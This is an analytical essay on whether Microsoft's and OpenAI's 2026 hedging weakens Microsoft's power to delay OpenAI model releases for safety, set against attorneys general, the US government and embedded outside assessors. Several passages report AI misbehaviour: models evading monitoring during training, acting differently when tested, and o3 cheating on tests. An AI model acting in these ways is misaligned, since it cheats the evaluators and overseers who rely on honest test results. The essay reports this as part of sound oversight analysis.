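OpenAI can now sell a model elsewhere if Microsoft refuses to host it, so a refusal hurts OpenAI much less than it would have before April 2026. The best counterargument is that OpenAI still needs Azure's computers, which it can't replace quickly. That is true for now, but Nadella doesn't expect it to last. He argued in June 2026 that a large cloud company can't rely on a single AI lab as its main customer because the labs will eventually build their own infrastructure, according to *微软CEO深度访谈*, 卜's Chinese report on Nadella's interview with the technology analyst Ben Thompson.

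Rival clouds would also gain if Microsoft refused to sell a model, because customers who wanted it would move to them. Amazon might hesitate to sell a model that Microsoft had publicly rejected as dangerous, especially since it could offer those customers Claude instead. But Amazon is a major investor in OpenAI, and there is no public sign that the two companies coordinate on safety. Agreeing not to sell a competitor's model could also get them into trouble with antitrust regulators.

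A third worry is that Microsoft will see OpenAI's models later, or see less of them. OpenAI has good commercial reasons to keep an unfinished model away from a company that is building its own. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, gives three reasons why this matters. A model can cause harm inside a company long before its release. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge from the finished model. And a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

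Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. If Microsoft got a model a week before launch, it might find a weak filter, but it would probably not discover that the model had tried to evade monitoring during training.

There is little evidence that Microsoft has already lost its early access to OpenAI's models. Its red team tested successive versions of GPT-5 in 2025, when both companies were already hedging. It is fair to expect OpenAI to share less as the two compete more, but that is still a prediction.

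The last part of the case is that competition rewards speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR found that o3 tended to cheat on tests and warned that testing before release isn't enough to manage the risks. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

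But this is weak evidence against hedging, because at the time developers could buy OpenAI's main models only through OpenAI's API or Azure. OpenAI had also rushed its tests of GPT-4o a year earlier, when it depended on Microsoft even more. Competition from Google and Anthropic would have pushed OpenAI to hurry in any case.

Because of hedging, OpenAI loses somewhat more when it delays a model. A Copilot customer who wants a better model this month may now get Claude or one of Microsoft's own models, and may not switch back when OpenAI's is ready. Microsoft would gain from some of the delays it might request, so OpenAI has reason to wonder whether a request is really about safety.

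### The case that hedging strengthened Microsoft

Microsoft can now do without OpenAI's models for much of its work. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Microsoft's AI chief told staff the company had trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power. A company with such a model can stop buying a supplier's without ruining its own products.

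Microsoft has also shown that it will move work to another supplier. Customers were unhappy with Copilot in mid-2025 because it had bugs and handled Excel and PowerPoint tasks poorly. Charles Lamanna, then a senior executive and now head of Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic to improve it. "At the time, that was heresy," he said later, as quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. His proposal was about quality, though, and there is no public case of Microsoft moving work away from OpenAI over safety.

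The economist Albert Hirschman would have called this exit. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a firm whose product gets worse. Customers can buy from someone else, which is exit, or complain in the hope of changing the product, which is voice. A customer who could easily leave usually gets more attention when complaining, which supports the view that hedging has strengthened Microsoft.

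Hirschman also noticed that exit can undermine voice. Nigeria's state railway performed badly, although it should have had an advantage over trucks in carrying goods long distances. He argued that competition from trucks made the railway worse. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks instead of pressing the railway to improve, and its managers didn't mind much because public money covered their losses.

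OpenAI is in a similar position when Copilot switches to Claude, because it loses little income. But it may lose one of its best-informed critics. Microsoft has engineers who can find faults in a model, and it has direct contact with the people who can fix them. If Microsoft uses GPT less, it will have less reason to spend weeks testing it.

Microsoft would put more pressure on OpenAI by ending its sales of computing to the company, but it would also have much more to lose. Microsoft also tends to settle. When OpenAI agreed to sell its agent service through Amazon, Microsoft "made some noises about disputing" the deal (Directions on Microsoft, 2026) but took no legal action. The dispute ended in a bargain, so Microsoft's objections may well have helped, but they give OpenAI little reason to think that Microsoft would accept a large loss over safety.

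Buying from several suppliers also lets Microsoft compare them. If Anthropic allows three weeks of testing before a launch and OpenAI allows one, Microsoft can ask OpenAI why. It couldn't make that comparison when OpenAI was its only source of leading models. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft planned to add safety scores to the rankings that help its cloud customers choose a model.

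Public safety scores could influence customers even if Microsoft never threatened anyone. But it's much easier to score hate speech than to measure whether a model would deceive its developers, so suppliers might improve whatever the ranking measures and neglect the rest. A customer choosing a programming model may also care more about finished code than about a few points on a safety scale.

### Could Microsoft set one standard for every supplier?

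A common standard is the most promising way for Microsoft to use its wider choice of models. It could, for example, require three weeks of access for its red team before it sold any powerful new model, including its own. Such a rule would cost OpenAI less than one that applied to OpenAI alone. Suppose a three-week delay would cost OpenAI 20 if only OpenAI had to wait, including 14 in sales lost to competitors who launched first. If those competitors had to wait too, the cost would fall to about 6, well below the 15 that OpenAI would lose from a break with Microsoft.

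The labs may be more willing to slow down if their competitors do too. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and the heads of two competing labs endorsed a public call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Endorsing the call required no action from Altman, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would accept a real delay. Microsoft's rule also wouldn't bind models sold only on other clouds, so some of the 14 would remain.

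*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and form a board committee to review the results. Microsoft could write these promises into its supply contracts instead of inventing its own standard. The accord is only "morally binding", in Trump's words, but a contract would let Microsoft stop selling a model if its developer broke the promises.

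Microsoft would have to explain why it hadn't made the same promises. It attended the White House meeting, but neither it nor Amazon signed the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft may have had good reasons, such as already having its own framework for dangerous models. Still, a supplier could easily answer a demand that Microsoft hadn't accepted for itself.

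Research on factories is a useful guide to how well buyers can enforce such standards. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) studied audits of more than 800 factories that supplied Nike in 51 countries and found that monitoring alone had limited results. Conditions improved more when Nike also helped factories address the causes of the problems, such as poor scheduling. For Microsoft, that would mean helping OpenAI repair the weaknesses its red team found, which it can do without making threats.

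Buyers also tend to reward good behaviour only modestly. Distelhorst and Locke (2018), in *Does Compliance Pay?*, studied about 2,000 factories over time and found that orders rose about 4% on average when a factory began to meet basic labour and environmental standards. A factory with $10 million of orders would gain $400,000, which would justify spending $100,000 on improvements but not $1 million (ignoring other benefits). Microsoft can offer OpenAI even less as a buyer, since OpenAI now earns so little from Microsoft's use of its models.

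Nike could usually find another factory to make the same shoe, but only a handful of companies can build a leading AI model. An AI lab also has more to lose from a safety failure than most factories do. Even so, the research suggests that a contract clause won't achieve much unless Microsoft checks compliance and is willing to lose sales to enforce it.

The argument that hedging strengthens Microsoft's hand therefore depends mostly on steps Microsoft could take but hasn't publicly taken. It is more plausible when Microsoft wants short tests or shared information than when it wants long delays. The ways hedging weakens Microsoft's hand are easier to document, because the companies have published the terms that let OpenAI take its models elsewhere.

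### What if Microsoft is the one in a hurry?

All of this treats Microsoft as the more cautious company. If Microsoft wants a model early and OpenAI wants to wait, hedging gives OpenAI more freedom to refuse.

Suppose Microsoft would gain 40 from early access to a model, while OpenAI would lose 25 through accidents and damaged trust if it released the model early. Before hedging, OpenAI would give in, because it would lose 35 from a break with Microsoft. After both companies have hedged, it would lose only 15 from a break, so it could hold out for more testing.

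While Azure was still OpenAI's only cloud, the forum discussion *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* raised the concern that Microsoft's power could make it harder for OpenAI to refuse to share a dangerous system. It assumed that Microsoft was the less careful of the two. If so, OpenAI's caution would matter little, because Microsoft would decide when people got the model. Microsoft reportedly launched Bing's chatbot despite OpenAI's warning, which makes the concern more than theoretical.

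OpenAI's freedom to refuse is limited because Microsoft's licence still entitles it to finished products, however many other clouds OpenAI uses. OpenAI has more control over when a research model becomes a product. But once Microsoft has a model, hedging does not stop Microsoft from adjusting it badly or releasing it too soon, which a commenter in the same discussion feared.

OpenAI may also now face pressure to move quickly from several sources instead of one. Amazon wants models to sell, investors want growth before a stock market listing, and the new data centres cost money whether or not a model is ready. OpenAI can refuse any one partner or investor more easily than it could once have refused Microsoft, but these pressures may all come at the same time.

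### Who else can slow OpenAI down?

Microsoft has more money at stake than anyone else who might ask OpenAI to wait, and that makes its threats less believable.

| Who | Main way to apply pressure | What they would lose by using it | Public record on releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Keep a model off its platform or refuse extra computing | Sales and part of the value of its stake | No documented delay |
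| Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Sue to enforce OpenAI's safety promises | Little, though California might lose some jobs | No documented delay |
| US government | Ask for a limited release, with legal powers in reserve | Some goodwill from the AI industry | Limited GPT-5.6 for about two weeks |
| Outside assessors | Test inside OpenAI and publish the results | Possibly their future access | Too early to tell |

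The attorneys general gained their leverage in 2025, when OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring. They used it to protect the power of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every board meeting of the for-profit company but can't serve on that board.

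OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also provides for quarterly meetings with senior managers and advance notice of any important change to the committee's authority. A court in San Francisco settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Microsoft and OpenAI have published nothing comparable about their joint safety board.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, promised to sue if necessary and told Delaware Public Media (2025), "you know I'm not shy". The threat is fairly believable because Delaware owns no shares in OpenAI and sells it no computing power. California has a little more to lose. Its agreement mentions the thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and OpenAI could threaten to move its headquarters on 21 days' notice.

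But the attorneys general don't approve individual models. If the committee properly examined a risky model and let OpenAI release it, the attorneys general might have no grounds to sue. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen doubts that the committee's parent nonprofit will ever be strict. He called its control "illusory" because it had never visibly imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

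The US government has already made OpenAI wait to release a model widely. In early June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a system to vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, Fortune (2026) reported. Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

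OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June and released it broadly on 9 July, after government tests. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI said a staggered release was not its preferred approach, so agreeing to one was a concession.

OpenAI had also just seen what might happen if it refused. That same month, the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw them. Microsoft has never publicly shown that it would accept a comparable fight with OpenAI over safety.

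The delay was short, though, and OpenAI had already expected it might need to release the model in stages. The government was worried mainly about national security, so it may not object to other dangers. Its attitude can also change quickly, and by September Trump was praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

The companies that signed the September accord have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

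OpenAI has already let in some outside assessors, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine the controls on them during training, testing or internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These assessors should see problems that Microsoft could miss if it tested only finished models.

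Altman pledged in September to let outside evaluators see what employees can see, but they get less access than that. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their investigations are valuable.

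None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. Assessors' main leverage is publicity, which OpenAI can limit by asking them to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. But it can't ask Apollo, one of the assessors, to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo found that a model had tried to evade monitoring, it could publish that conclusion and explain what OpenAI had asked it to leave out.
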